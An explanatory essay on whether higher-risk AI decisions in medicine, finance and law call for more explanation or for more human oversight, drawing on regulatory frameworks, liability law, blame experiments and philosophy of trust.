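# Does higher risk call for more explanation or more human oversight of AI decisions?

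## What the disagreement is about

Hospitals, banks, courts and public offices use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to make decisions about people, or to advise the staff who make them. The resulting mistakes range from wasting a few minutes of a customer's time to causing a patient's death. Two safeguards, explanation and human oversight, come up repeatedly in writing about the more serious mistakes. An explanation is an account of why a system gave a particular output, in terms the recipient can understand. Human oversight means the arrangements that let a person check, change, reject or stop what a system does.

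One claim is that the more severe the harm from a wrong decision would be, the more the decision needs an explanation. The usual reason is that someone must answer for the error afterwards. The other claim is that more severe harm calls for more human involvement, usually because people must trust the decision, and that trust requires transparency.

Policy documents contain both claims. In 2019 the European Commission's expert group on AI published ethics guidelines with a principle of "explicability". A think tank's policy brief, cep's *Ethics Guidelines for AI*, summarises this as a clearly communicated purpose, transparent processes and decisions that are as explainable as possible. Under the guidelines, the need for explicability is "highly dependent on the context and the severity of the consequences" of a wrong output (quoted in greentfrapp, 2019, *European Commission's Ethics Guidelines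 for Trustworthy AI*). Singapore's data protection regulator, the PDPC, similarly ties human involvement to risk. Its Model AI Governance Framework of 2020 gives organisations a matrix of the severity and probability of harm for working out how much human involvement a decision needs. In a low-risk example from the PDPC's booklet *Responsible AI Made Easy for Organisations* (2020), a shop could consider letting its product recommendation system run with no human involvement, because shoppers can ignore a poor recommendation. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) argues more generally for oversight that matches the level of risk.

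A hospital might use two AI systems, one that identifies a patient's most likely rash from a photograph and another that recommends a chemotherapy dose based on a cancer patient's weight, kidney function and blood counts. A mistake about the rash usually means two weeks with the wrong cream, while a mistake about the dose can poison the patient or leave the tumour to grow. Both claims imply that the hospital should add something to the dosing system, but they differ over whether it should be more explanation or more human oversight.

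### Severity, probability and reversibility

People often state both claims in terms of "risk", which leaves it unclear whether they mean risk or only severity. Severity is how bad the harm is if a decision is wrong. Risk combines severity with the probability of the harm. The European Union's AI Act defines risk the same way, in the text on the European Commission's *Article 3* page.

Severity and risk can rank the systems differently. Suppose, for illustration, that the rash system is wrong for one patient in ten and the dosing system recommends a dangerous dose for one patient in a thousand. If both see the same number of patients, there are 100 wrong creams for every dangerous dose. Anyone who ties safeguards to severity would put the dosing system first, whatever the error rates. Tying them to risk means multiplying probability by severity, so the ranking depends on how many wasted fortnights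 are as bad as one dangerous dose. If the number is above 100, the dosing system carries the greater risk, and most people would put it far above that. But if the dosing system erred only once in a million patients, the threshold would be 100,000, and the answer would be less obvious.

A system's severity also varies from case to case. Most rashes are a nuisance, but a few are the first sign of a blood infection that can kill within a day. A hospital that chooses safeguards for the rash system based on the typical patient will have the wrong ones for the rare patient in danger.

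Reversibility is a separate matter. A doctor can replace the wrong cream but can't take back a drug that has already damaged the heart. The PDPC treats reversibility, along with a person's ability to obtain recourse, as a factor outside its two axes. The AI Act also lists it separately, and the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya adds that outcomes with an adverse impact on health do not count as easily reversible. Read literally, that would cover the wrong cream too. Singapore's IMDA, which is responsible for the country's digital industry, instead counts reversibility as part of risk for AI agents (systems that carry out actions on their own), along with the scope of an agent's actions and its level of autonomy.

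Most experiments use another word, "stakes", for how much a decision matters to the people it affects. A volunteer who reads about a "high-stakes" diagnosis may be reacting to how severe, likely or permanent an error seems, and the label alone does not distinguish between these.

### Explanation and transparency

Transparency means openness about a system and its use, including who decides, how the developers tested the system and how it works. Explanation is one part of transparency. The American, Canadian and British medical regulators make a similar distinction in their joint principles, the FDA's *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*. They define transparency to include a device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic, meaning the basis on which it reached a result. Explainability is the degree to which a person can understand that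 logic.

A hospital could therefore publish the dosing system's error rate, describe its training data and name the doctor in charge of it, and still have nobody able to tell a woman why the system recommended her dose. A system is opaque if nobody can explain its individual outputs in understandable terms. Publishing its test results may be very useful, but it doesn't explain those outputs.

In practice, people use "explanation" more loosely than this. *What goes into an explanation?*, by the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, lists six types. One is a "responsibility explanation", which tells people who manages the system and whom to contact for a human review. Under the narrower definition, that is transparency. The ICO's "rationale explanation", which gives the reasons that led to a decision, comes closest to what the narrower definition calls an explanation. Two people can therefore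 agree that a cancer patient deserves "an explanation" while one means the reasons for the dose and the other means the name and telephone number of someone to contact.

An explanation can also be clear but false. Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020), in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, require an explanation to be both interpretable and faithful. They consider it interpretable if it gives a single, unambiguous rationale in compact form, and faithful if it is true to the model and complete enough for someone to work out the output from the input. A simple model serves as its own explanation, so the explanation is faithful by design. A complex model needs a separate method to produce an explanation, and the result may be plausible but misdescribe what produced the output.

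A good explanation method can reveal differences between models that performance figures miss. *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) compares two neural networks that used data from ventilated patients and had almost the same accuracy, 86.5% and 87.1%. A technique that ranks the inputs by importance showed that one network gave age and gender hardly any weight and the other gave them more. A regulator who saw only the accuracy figures would not have known to ask about this. The paper also notes that such techniques describe which inputs carried weight but do not supply good reasons for the weighting, which have to come from the people who chose the data and trained the model. Accountability, the duty of an identifiable party to answer for a decision and bear the consequences, therefore rests with people even where the technical explanation is excellent.

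### Who receives the explanation, and when

A patient may want to know whether to consent to a treatment or contest it. A clinician has to decide whether to act on the system's output, and an accident investigator wants to know what went wrong and whether it will happen again. McDermid and colleagues match these purposes to different explanations. Patients and clinicians need one when the decision is made. After an incident, investigators need an explanation of the whole model as well as the single output. Regulators need one before anyone uses the system.

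*Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) reaches a similar position from law and economics, arguing that explainability cannot be separated from the particular harm it is meant to address. Explaining a driverless car's crash to investigators is a different task from helping doctors learn the limits of a diagnostic tool. *Explainable AI, but explainable to whom?* (2021) followed the development of a real system for classifying COVID-19 patients for intensive care and found that the developers, subject experts, decision makers and wider audience had different needs. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) adds managers, regulators and auditors to the list, some of whom may want rigorous documentation that would be of little use at a bedside.

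The timing of an explanation matters most when harm is irreversible. An explanation that reaches an oncologist before an infusion can prevent an overdose. The same explanation a month later can help the family challenge the hospital or help the hospital protect its next patient, but it can't help the patient who received the drug. A demand for "more explanation" of dangerous decisions is incomplete unless it specifies whether the explanation should come before or after the decision is carried out.

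### Forms of human oversight

The most demanding form of oversight is the human in the loop, in which a person reviews each decision before it takes effect. The PDPC describes a system that only makes recommendations, with nothing happening unless a person actively approves it. Its example is a doctor who uses AI to find possible diagnoses but makes the final decision.

A looser form of oversight has a person monitor the system, with the power to take over or stop it. The PDPC calls this person over the loop, or on the loop, and compares them to a driver who changes a navigation system's route on the way. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the labels differently, reserving "over the loop" for approval and "on the loop" for monitoring. It recommends combining types of oversight according to the stakes, with case-by-case review for larger decisions and for vulnerable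 people. It also notes that over-the-loop oversight scales well but detects harm to individuals late.

Someone can also bear final responsibility for a system without seeing any individual case. For example, a medical director might approve its purchase and answer for its results. *AI and Human Oversight* and others call a similar arrangement "human in command", meaning that people keep authority over whether and how an organisation uses the system. All these arrangements involve a human, but they protect a given patient to very different degrees.

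Even a reviewer who sees every case may add little because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. An oncologist with forty doses to approve in a morning could easily fall into it. In some settings, reviewing each case is impossible, and the PDPC gives high-speed financial trading as an example. For safety-critical systems, it advises that a person should be able to take control or, failing that, that the system should shut down safely.

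For the hospital, the two safeguards might look like this:

| | Rash system | Chemotherapy dosing system |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation for the patient | The patch is ring-shaped with a scaly edge, which fits ringworm | Your kidneys clear the drug slowly, so the dose is a fifth below the usual one |
| Explanation for the clinician | The areas of the photograph that counted most, beside similar confirmed cases | The weight of each input, and the dose the system would recommend with normal kidney function |
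| Explanation for the investigator | Why the system missed a dangerous rash, and whether it misses more of them on dark skin | The inputs and model version behind an overdose, and whether other patients met the same fault |
| Review of each case | A nurse or doctor confirms the diagnosis before treatment | An oncologist or pharmacist approves every dose before the infusion |
| Monitoring with power to stop | A dermatologist checks a weekly sample and can switch the system off | A pharmacist watches for unusual doses and can halt treatment |
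| Final responsibility | The head of dermatology answers for the system's use | The head of oncology answers for the system's use |

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The argument for human involvement appeals to trust, which people easily confuse with reliance. Trust is the willingness to depend on someone or something whose failure could harm you. Reliance is acting on a system's output, whether or not you trust it. An oncologist whose hospital requires her to use an AI dosing system may rely on it every day while distrusting it. Her patient may trust her completely without knowing that the system exists.

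Trustworthiness differs from both because it concerns whether the trust is deserved. People could trust a dosing system that makes frequent errors because its screen is well designed and presents results confidently, and they could also not trust an excellent system. A safeguard that raises trust is therefore beneficial only if the system and the people around it deserve that trust.

Some philosophers would object to speaking of trust in a machine. Goisauf, Cano Abadía and colleagues, in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and the Future of Medical AI*, draw on the philosopher Annette Baier, who held that reliance concerns another's competence, while trust involves depending on their goodwill. Software has no goodwill. The experts at their workshop judged tools by reliability and credibility, and located trust mainly in the people and institutions behind the tools. Goisauf and colleagues also report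 a sociological view, associated with Anthony Giddens, that people use trust to manage partial understanding and don't need it when their knowledge is complete. If that is right, the claim that trust requires transparency is too simple.

### When the two claims conflict

The claims, as stated, are compatible. A hospital can require both a faithful explanation of every chemotherapy dose and an oncologist's approval, and the 2019 European guidelines include both a requirement for human agency and oversight and a principle of explicability. The claims conflict only when the hospital cannot fully meet both demands.

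Explanation and oversight commonly compete for money and time. Markus and colleagues note that explanations take time to design and to use, and may not be worth it where a model has no significant impact or has already been shown to work well. Reviewers cost money too. If the hospital can afford either a second pharmacist or a rebuilt system that explains its doses, it has to choose. An oncologist with five minutes in a consultation can study the system's reasons or work out the dose independently, but probably cannot do both well.

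Accuracy is harder to give up. McDermid and colleagues hold that models people can interpret directly are less powerful than many alternatives, though Markus and colleagues say the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy occurs only sometimes. Suppose an opaque dosing system makes five dangerous errors in 10,000 patients and an interpretable one makes ten. Choosing the interpretable system would then result in five more dangerous doses, unless its explanations let staff catch at least that many. Human review can also reduce accuracy when a reviewer overrules a correct recommendation.

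The other disagreement is over whether explanation and oversight can substitute for each other. One supplier may argue that its dosing system doesn't need to explain its doses because an oncologist signs off every one. Another may argue that its system explains every dose so well that the signature is a formality. The PDPC's account of the human in the loop makes the first argument harder to defend, since it requires the system to give the doctor enough information for an informed decision, such as the factors behind a recommendation and their weighting. The ICO likewise tells organisations that having a human in the loop does not release them from transparency requirements. Neither requirement proves that an oncologist needs the system's reasons to spot a bad dose. She might spot it from the patient's notes and her own calculation, which would lend some support to the first supplier's argument.

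## Why serious harm may call for explanation

The argument for explanation starts from accountability. Bagave, Westberg and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems*, adopt a definition under which people must answer for failing to act as well as for what they do. The argument then has four steps:

1. When a decision does serious harm, someone must answer for it.
2. Answering for a decision includes saying why it came out as it did.
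3. If an AI system made or shaped the decision, saying why means explaining the system's output.
4. So the worse the harm could be, the greater the need for an explanation.

Bagave and colleagues support the first step, saying that accountability matters so much in healthcare because the decisions concern a person's health. For the second, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) write in *Accountability of AI Under the Law* that in many American civil cases, once the injured party has presented evidence of a wrong decision, the other side must offer an innocent explanation or concede the error. They also recommend that AI systems be able to explain a decision wherever the law would require a person to, so that nobody can escape the duty to explain by handing the decision to software. The fourth step resembles the sentence in the European expert group's 2019 guidelines saying that the need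 for explicability depends on how severe the consequences of a wrong output would be.

That sentence is a weaker claim than the fourth step, because explicability in the guidelines covers more than explanations of single decisions. Just before that sentence, the guidelines say that people cannot always explain why a model produced a particular output. In such cases other measures may be necessary, and greentfrapp quotes the examples: "traceability, auditability and transparent communication on system capabilities". A hospital with an opaque dosing system could therefore satisfy the principle by keeping good records and stating frankly what the system can do. The guidelines call for explicability because people cannot properly contest a decision without information about it.

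The third step is the easiest to doubt. The duty to answer falls on people, and a grieving family may want to know why the head of oncology bought the system, how she tested it and who was checking the doses. She could answer all of that without knowing why the system recommended a given dose. Bagave and colleagues themselves say that explainability is only a tool for accountability and doesn't solve the whole problem.

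### When people owe an explanation

Doshi-Velez and colleagues found that society expects human decision-makers to explain a decision when three conditions hold. The decision must have affected someone other than the person who made it. Knowing whether it was wrong must have some value, usually because people could then assign blame and pay compensation, or decide better next time. Finally, people must have some reason to suspect an error, such as an improper input, a result that makes no sense, or a decision-maker who stood to gain from deciding badly.

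The four-step argument leaves out how strongly people suspect a mistake. Doshi-Velez and colleagues say that after a serious injury that a court could plainly redress, people might require less evidence of a mistake before they demand an explanation. This matters in oncology because patients sometimes die from a correctly calculated dose, and a family may have little beyond the death itself to suggest that something went wrong. But strong suspicion can also justify demanding an explanation for a minor harm. If the rash system kept missing ringworm on dark skin, patients would have a good claim to know why, even though each suffered only two more weeks of itching.

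American law does not consistently require more explanation for more serious decisions either. A judge can rule on a request for a hearing with little or no explanation but must give reasons for a criminal sentence, which fits the argument. Yet nobody can compel jurors to say why they believed a witness, even though a jury's decision can matter just as much. One justification is that public accountability might push jurors towards popular verdicts that are legally wrong. Doshi-Velez and colleagues see no need to give AI systems this protection, since software does not feel social pressure.

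### Finding the cause of a fatal dose

Suppose the hospital's dosing system recommends twice the safe dose for a woman with failing kidneys. Her oncologist approves it, the drug damages her bone marrow, and eleven days later she dies of an infection her body could not fight. The investigators start with the log of what the system received and recommended. If the log contains a normal kidney result where the laboratory had reported a poor one, they have found the cause. Explaining the system's output would add almost nothing, because the system handled the wrong number correctly.

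If the inputs were right, the fault probably lies in how the system used them. The investigators can learn from test records how often it recommends dangerous doses, and perhaps that it does so more often for patients with poor kidney function. But as Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out, figures about overall performance cannot establish blame or innocence for one decision. If the system errs once in a thousand cases, the investigators cannot tell from that rate whether it erred in this woman's case.

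The investigators can learn more by re-running the system with her data and changing only the kidney result. If the recommended dose is the same whether her kidneys are healthy or failing, the kidney result did not affect the dose, though it should have halved it. Doshi-Velez and colleagues would call this finding an explanation. For them, an explanation must answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing one of them would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases came out differently. Investigators can often answer these by varying the inputs, without looking inside the system, so the manufacturer can keep its trade secrets. Even if a system gives an oncologist no reasons, an investigator with a working copy and a month to test it may therefore still be able to find some.

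A built-in explanation helps most when there are many inputs. This dosing system uses a handful, but Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that clinical systems may take in tens of thousands of variables about a patient's diagnoses, drugs and procedures. Changing them one at a time would be slow and could miss a fault that appears only when two of them combine. If the explanation ranks the inputs, investigators can see which to check first. It is more useful if it is in doctors' terms, such as sepsis, but developers usually have to choose those terms in advance and train the system to recognise them.

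Explaining an AI system's decision after serious harm depends on preparation. A doctor can usually give her reasons afterwards even if she never wrote them down, but an AI system keeps no record of a decision unless its designers make it do so. They may prefer to delete the data to save storage and protect privacy. If a system could kill someone, that is a good reason to store its inputs, outputs and exact version from the first day of use.

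### Deciding who was at fault

Once the investigators know that the system ignored the kidney result, they have to divide the fault among the oncologist, the hospital and the manufacturer. Ordinary records can help them with much of this. The manufacturer's test records should show whether it tried the system on patients with failing kidneys, and its instructions should show whether it warned the hospital about poor results. The hospital's files should show whether it trained its staff and installed updates. The log may even show how long the oncologist spent on the recommendation before approving it.

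Her own fault depends on what she could have known. *Explainability matters* (Wei, Verona and colleagues, 2025) defines negligence as the failure to exercise reasonable care in specific circumstances. If her screen showed that the system had assumed healthy kidneys, a careful oncologist would have noticed the conflict with the patient's notes. If it showed only a number, the investigators have to ask whether the number alone should have alarmed her. An explanation produced a month later can't settle this, because she never saw it. Bagave and colleagues cite C. Ewuoso's argument that clinicians cannot be completely accountable for decisions they make with opaque systems, since accountability requires control over a decision and awareness of its consequences.

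### The Oracle and the AI Colleague

Wei and colleagues compare two extreme systems. One, the "Oracle", gives a conclusion without reasons. If a doctor follows a correct conclusion, she is not liable. If she follows a wrong one, she can argue that the system's agreement with her shows she was not careless, or that the manufacturer sold a defective product, so she bears only part of the liability or none. If she rejects a correct conclusion, she bears all the liability.

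In their model, *p* is the probability that the Oracle is right, *L* is the cost of bearing full liability, and *s* is the share of that cost that falls on a doctor who followed a wrong conclusion. Always agreeing costs her (1 − *p*) × *s* × *L* on average, while always disagreeing costs *p* × *L*, so agreeing is cheaper whenever *p* is greater than *s* / (1 + *s*). If she would bear half the liability, agreeing is cheaper at any accuracy above one third. If she would bear all of it, the threshold rises to one half, and a regulator is unlikely to approve a system less accurate than that. A doctor who cared only about her own liability would therefore always agree, even when her own assessment of the patient differed. Wei and colleagues call this a new form of defensive medicine, which means departing from good practice solely to avoid lawsuits and complaints. A more familiar form is ordering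 unnecessary tests.

The "AI Colleague" explains its conclusions as precisely as a doctor would. The doctor can now judge them, so she bears full liability for following a wrong conclusion or rejecting a right one. In this version of the model, she chooses between agreeing every time and assessing each conclusion independently. Independent assessment is better for her if her diligence, on a scale from 0 to 1, exceeds a threshold. This threshold falls as the explanation improves, so better explanations give less diligent doctors a reason to assess conclusions independently. For a system that is right 70% of the time, the formula gives a threshold of about 0.81 if the explanation has a quality of 0.5, and 0.5 if the explanation is perfect.

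The payoffs are hypothetical and the model contains no data, so its conclusions depend on its assumptions, some of which are doubtful. It assumes that the doctor with the Oracle can only agree every time or disagree every time, while the doctor with the AI Colleague can also check each case. A real oncologist could work out a dose from the patient's notes before looking at the Oracle's, and would probably notice a tenfold error without any explanation. The model also assumes that the doctor gets better at spotting errors as the system becomes more accurate, although a long run of correct doses might make her less watchful. The encouraging result also requires a nearly perfect explanation. For a system that is right 99% of the time and has an explanation of quality 0.9, the same formula gives a threshold of about 0.92, so all but the most diligent doctors would again do better to agree every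 time.

A good explanation can move liability from the manufacturer to the doctor. This makes it clearer who must answer, which is the aim of the accountability argument. Wei and colleagues say that, once a system is accurate enough for certification, its manufacturer benefits more from explainability than from further accuracy, because explainability transfers control and responsibility to the practitioner. An oncologist with one minute for each dose could become fully liable because of explanations she had no time to read.

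### Explanations that point the wrong way

Suppose the dosing system had displayed the message "dose reduced for poor kidney function" although it never used the kidney result. The message would have reassured the oncologist, and investigators who believed it might have looked for a mistake in the pharmacy. Wei and colleagues describe this danger and its opposite, in which a bad explanation makes a correct conclusion look wrong and the doctor rejects it. They argue that in both cases the manufacturer could be solely liable if a diligent doctor could not have detected the mismatch. Liability would move back to the manufacturer, however, only if someone discovered that the explanation was unfaithful.

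Investigators can test for this. Doshi-Velez and colleagues propose treating the explanation as a separate system that makes its own predictions. If the message about the kidneys is true, the recommended dose should rise when investigators enter a healthy kidney result. If the dose does not change, the explanation is false. By repeating such checks on many patients, investigators can measure how often the explanations are faithful and identify the cases where they aren't. A regulator could then require faithful explanations for a certain share of decisions, or for the most dangerous kinds.

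The oncologist's account of why she approved the dose may be no more reliable. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that people are notoriously inaccurate when they explain their decisions afterwards, and nobody can rerun her decision with a different kidney result. The risk of unfaithful explanations is a good reason to distrust what a screen displays until someone has tested it, but a weaker reason to do without explanations, since investigators would then depend more heavily on the memories of people who might be to blame.

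### Whom people blame

If explanations reveal who is responsible, they might also change whom the public blames. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, tested this in three online experiments with 1,153 people in total. In the first, an AI system rejected a woman's job application. In the other two, a hospital's AI system classified an emergency patient (a woman or, in some versions, an African American patient) as non-critical and left the patient waiting for eight hours. Participants read no explanation, an ordinary one, such as that the patient had no pre-existing conditions, or a discriminatory one, such as that the patient was a woman. In the hospital experiments, half the participants read that the patient then saw a doctor and received medication, and the other half read that the patient died.

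Participants rated how much blame each party deserved, from 0 (none) to 6 (extreme). The averages were:

| Experiment | Party | No explanation | Ordinary explanation | Discriminatory explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job application (209 people) | Developer | 3.51 | 3.78 | 5.25 |
| | Employer | 3.91 | 3.90 | 5.07 |
| | AI system | 3.25 | 2.68 | 3.18 |
| Emergency patient (406 people) | Developer | 4.27 | 3.96 | 4.96 |
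| | Hospital | 4.74 | 4.54 | 5.06 |
| | AI system | 3.62 | 3.04 | 3.71 |
| Emergency patient, more versions (538 people) | Developer | 3.88 | 4.02 | 4.88 |
| | Hospital | 4.65 | 4.69 | 4.93 |
| | AI system | 3.05 | 3.19 | 3.17 |

When Lima and colleagues combined the three experiments, an ordinary explanation had no significant effect on how much participants blamed any party, although they had clearly noticed the explanation. A discriminatory explanation raised blame most for the developer, less for the employer or hospital, and hardly at all for the AI system.

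The patient's death affected how people judged the hospital more than the explanation did. It raised the hospital's average rating from 4.40 to 5.16 in the second experiment and from 4.35 to 5.17 in the third. If severe harm made people rely more on an explanation when assigning blame, the explanation should have had a larger effect when the patient died. Lima and colleagues found no significant difference in its effect in the second experiment, and any differences in the third were very small.

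This is evidence against the idea that simply providing an explanation directs blame towards the responsible people. People changed their minds because the explanation showed them that the decision was discriminatory. Lima and colleagues point out that developers control what an explanation reveals and could design one that hides discrimination, which is another reason to test for faithfulness. The experiments are weaker evidence about courts and hospital inquiries. They measured how members of the public reacted to one-sentence explanations, and the AI system decided alone, so participants had no oncologist to blame. An investigator who has to apportion negligence may need an explanation that wouldn't change the public's opinion.

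### Compensating the family

Strict liability makes a defendant pay for an injury it caused, whether or not the defendant was careless. Doshi-Velez and colleagues give American product liability as an example. Someone injured by a badly designed product can recover damages without anyone asking how the manufacturer arrived at the design. The aim is to place the burden of inspection and testing on manufacturers, who have the expertise for it. Under this rule, the dead woman's family could receive compensation, and the manufacturer would have a financial reason to make safer systems, even if nobody explained the dose.

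The family would still have to prove that the system was defective and that the defect caused her death. Wei and colleagues report that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 defines a defect as a lack of the safety a consumer is entitled to expect. A doubled dose of a toxic drug fits that definition well. A diagnostic system that misses a tumour is a harder case, because the manufacturer can argue that it performed poorly without being unsafe. Proof is also expensive. According to a 2018 study that Wei and colleagues cite, claimants in 25 EU countries litigated only 547 product liability cases between 2000 and 2016. Litigation costs grow with the complexity of the technology, so a family may find it easier to sue the doctor or the hospital, even when the manufacturer is at fault.

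The European Commission's 2022 proposal for the revised directive tried to make proof easier. According to *A risk-based approach to assessing liability risk for AI-driven harms* (Narayanan and Potkewitz, 2024), a claimant could ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer failed to comply, the court could presume the product was defective. The court could also presume a defect or causal link that was too hard to prove because of technical or scientific complexity, if there was sufficient relevant evidence.

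Rules like these would let the family win without an explanation, but they would also make it riskier for the manufacturer not to have one. The manufacturer would have a good answer to the claim if it could trace the dose to a wrong laboratory result, but with an opaque system and poor logs it might have to pay for a death it did not cause. The proposed defences would also reopen the question of what went wrong. Narayanan and Potkewitz describe one for defects that were unforeseeable given the scientific knowledge available when the product went on the market, and another for defects that probably arose later. The investigators might settle whether the second applies by entering the woman's data into the version originally sold.

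The family may also want more than money. A settlement could leave them unsure whether the oncologist had been careless or the system had been dangerous for years. The system's accuracy for other patients does not explain why this one died, though a manufacturer may also argue that the system is accurate enough to need no explanation.

### Preventing the next death

An explanation that comes too late for the woman who died may still protect many later patients, because the same software may be recommending doses in a hundred other hospitals. Doshi-Velez and colleagues see no value in an explanation when there is no recourse and the situation will not recur, and give a gambler's winning bet at roulette as an example. But a fault in widely used dosing software is likely to recur, and an explanation may help someone correct it.

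Much of the preventive work does not need an explanation, though. The hospital could stop using the system for anyone with poor kidney function, and compare every past recommendation with a standard dosing formula to find other patients who received too much. Statistics may even work better than an explanation here, since Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that some subtle errors show up only in aggregate. The explanation matters more when the manufacturer tries to repair the system. Knowing that the kidney result had no effect on the dose narrows the search, but the engineers still have to find out whether the cause was bad training data or a bad algorithm. If they only adjust the doses that looked wrong, the same fault may reappear in patients whom nobody has checked.

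Knowing they will have to explain a decision might also make people more careful beforehand, although Doshi-Velez and colleagues report that this can have both good and bad effects on their choices. An explanation could have saved the woman only by leading the oncologist to notice the mistake before the infusion. The argument for providing an explanation before treatment depends on whether explanations help doctors catch dangerous errors, rather than on anyone's duty to answer for the harm afterwards.

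## Why serious harm may call for a human

The argument for human involvement starts before any harm occurs, when a patient has to decide whether to accept a treatment that could kill her. It has five steps:

1. The more harm a wrong decision could do, the more people need to trust the decision before they accept it.
2. Trust requires transparency about how and why someone or something reached the decision.
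3. An opaque AI system cannot provide this transparency.
4. A person who understands the case and answers for the decision can provide it.
5. So the worse the possible harm, the greater the need for a person to be involved.

Von Eschenbach's *Transparency and the Black Box Problem* (2021) supports the first three steps. He writes that trust becomes a more urgent question as people rely on AI to protect their health and safety, that trust is impossible without transparency, and that deep learning systems are too opaque to be trusted. For the fourth step, Scientific American's *How Can We Trust AI If We Don’t Know How It Works* describes a hypothetical self-driving car that must either hit a child or swerve and risk injuring its passengers. A human driver could explain the choice, which supports trust, but nobody can find the car's reasons in its software's trillions of parameters.

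People may accept a dangerous decision without much trust if refusing it is also dangerous. For example, a woman with leukaemia who has only one drug left to try may take it from a hospital she distrusts. Hatherley writes in *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* that illness forces patients to trust another person. To an observer, such trust can look much like having no choice. The argument from trust therefore works best for patients who could refuse the treatment or go elsewhere.

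### Why trust might require transparency

The claim that trust requires transparency is common in medical writing. Of the 33 papers covered by the review *Ethical, legal, and social issues of AI use in emergency healthcare*, 19 discussed trust and several made this claim, but none explicitly defined trust.

Von Eschenbach defines trust and argues in stages that it requires transparency. You can rely on a barista if you have good reason to think she is competent. Trust also makes you vulnerable, so you need good reason to believe that the other person would act on your behalf. In his example, an investor committed to fighting climate change may feel betrayed if a broker knowingly puts the money into coal, even if the investment pays well. To judge whether people would act on your behalf, you therefore need some insight into how and why they do things.

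A cancer patient can be in the same position as the investor. Some chemotherapy drugs damage the nerves in the hands, and a violinist might accept a slightly higher chance of relapse to keep the feeling in her fingers. If the developers trained a dosing system only to shrink tumours, it could do that very well and still recommend a dose she would refuse.

But she could learn this without an explanation of her own dose. The hospital could tell her what the developers trained the system to achieve, even if nobody can explain its individual outputs. The investor likewise needs to know the broker's policy on coal, but not the reasons for every trade. Von Eschenbach's examples therefore support openness about a system's aims more directly than they support explaining each decision.

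A system can use unacceptable methods that its stated aim doesn't reveal. Von Eschenbach mentions software that assesses loan applicants partly by their postcodes, which disadvantages minority communities. He also discusses COMPAS, a commercial tool that several American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS was much more likely to wrongly rate black defendants as high-risk than white defendants. Later analysts questioned that conclusion but raised other serious concerns that a lack of transparency had hidden. A patient might reasonably want evidence of how a system behaves as well as a statement of its purpose.

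Even if trust requires transparency, the obvious remedy for an opaque dosing system is one that explains its doses, which does not require a human. Von Eschenbach replies that current techniques for explaining AI do little to make complex models less opaque to most people. His example is Deep Patient, a neural network that researchers trained on 12 years of medical records from 700,000 patients. It predicted some future illnesses, including schizophrenia and cancer, better than simpler algorithms or people could, but the researchers did not know how. A doctor who relayed one of its predictions would not know either, so adding a human makes the decision more transparent only if she has her own reasons for it.

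### What a clinician can answer for

The argument therefore also needs the premise that patients and colleagues can question a clinician, get reasons from her and hold her responsible, but cannot do the same with an AI system. Hanhart and Zohar (2026) defend a version of this premise in *When the Algorithm Speaks First*. They accept that human experts are often opaque, and that a radiologist may be unable to say why a lump on a scan looks malignant. But her colleagues can still question her, argue with her and hold her responsible, and her profession punishes incompetence.

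The radiologist earns trust by being answerable for her judgement, even though that judgement is still opaque. The claim that trust requires transparency is therefore too strong for human experts as well.

The premise is weaker when the clinician uses a system she cannot explain. Suppose a patient asks an oncologist, "Why this dose?" If the oncologist worked out the dose herself and the system produced the same result, she can give her own reasons, and the system's opacity hardly matters. If she relied on the system, she may still be able to say that its developers tested it on patients with similar kidneys, that she checked the inputs and that she found no reason in the notes to doubt the result. These are good reasons to rely on the system, but they don't explain the dose. If she can say only that the hospital uses this software, she is what *AI and Its Shifting Roles in the Therapeutic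 Relationship* calls a mere conveyor of the AI's will.

She may be legally responsible in all three cases. *Before and beyond trust* (Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues, 2021) cites legal scholars who found that gaps in English law seem to protect technology companies while leaving clinicians answerable for defects in the AI systems they choose to use. But her responsibility gives the patient a reason for trust only if it makes her more careful and her care can affect the outcome. If she has no way to check the dose, the family may be able to sue her over a mistake, but her signature does little to prevent one.

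Whether an oncologist can check an AI's result depends partly on the other evidence she has. Hanhart and Zohar describe a study in which Lebovitz and colleagues observed radiologists using AI tools in three departments of a teaching hospital. The radiologists in only one department worked out how the AI's result related to their own reading. Those in the other two either accepted the result without scrutiny or dismissed it without engaging with it. Radiologists reading chest CT scans could scroll through neighbouring slices, change the contrast and compare earlier scans. Those reading a single X-ray of a hand had almost nothing to check the AI's result against. An oncologist with blood tests and a standard dosing formula is more like the radiologists reading CT scans.

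A more accurate system also gives a clinician less reason to use her own judgement. Hatherley argues that if AI comes to outperform doctors at diagnosing patients and choosing treatments, doctors will have an obligation to defer to it. This obligation is stronger when errors could cause severe harm, because it matters more that patients get the judgement less likely to be dangerously wrong. If the dosing system makes one fatal error for every five that oncologists make, a patient has good reason to want an oncologist who usually follows it. But that oncologist will have fewer reasons of her own to give when the patient asks about the dose.

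### Whether patients can trust software

Hatherley holds that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. He imagines a thief who plans to burgle a house on Monday because the owner always goes out on Mondays. The thief relies on her routine, but it would be odd to say that he trusts her. A man with chronic pain does trust the doctor who has supported him for 15 years. Hatherley considers several explanations of the difference, including that we trust people who take our interests into account because those interests are ours, and that trusting people places them under an obligation. Software has no motives and cannot bear obligations.

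Ryan (2020) similarly concludes in *In AI We Trust* that AI meets the requirements of the "rational" account of trust, but that this account describes a form of reliance rather than trust.

If Hatherley and Ryan are right, even a perfect explanation of the dose would not let the patient trust the system, because making a system transparent does not give it goodwill. A patient who needs someone to trust would therefore need a person, and would have to depend on that person's judgement. Hatherley worries that patients who come to rely on AI will lose trusting relationships with their doctors, and a doctor who only reads out the system's recommendations would not prevent this.

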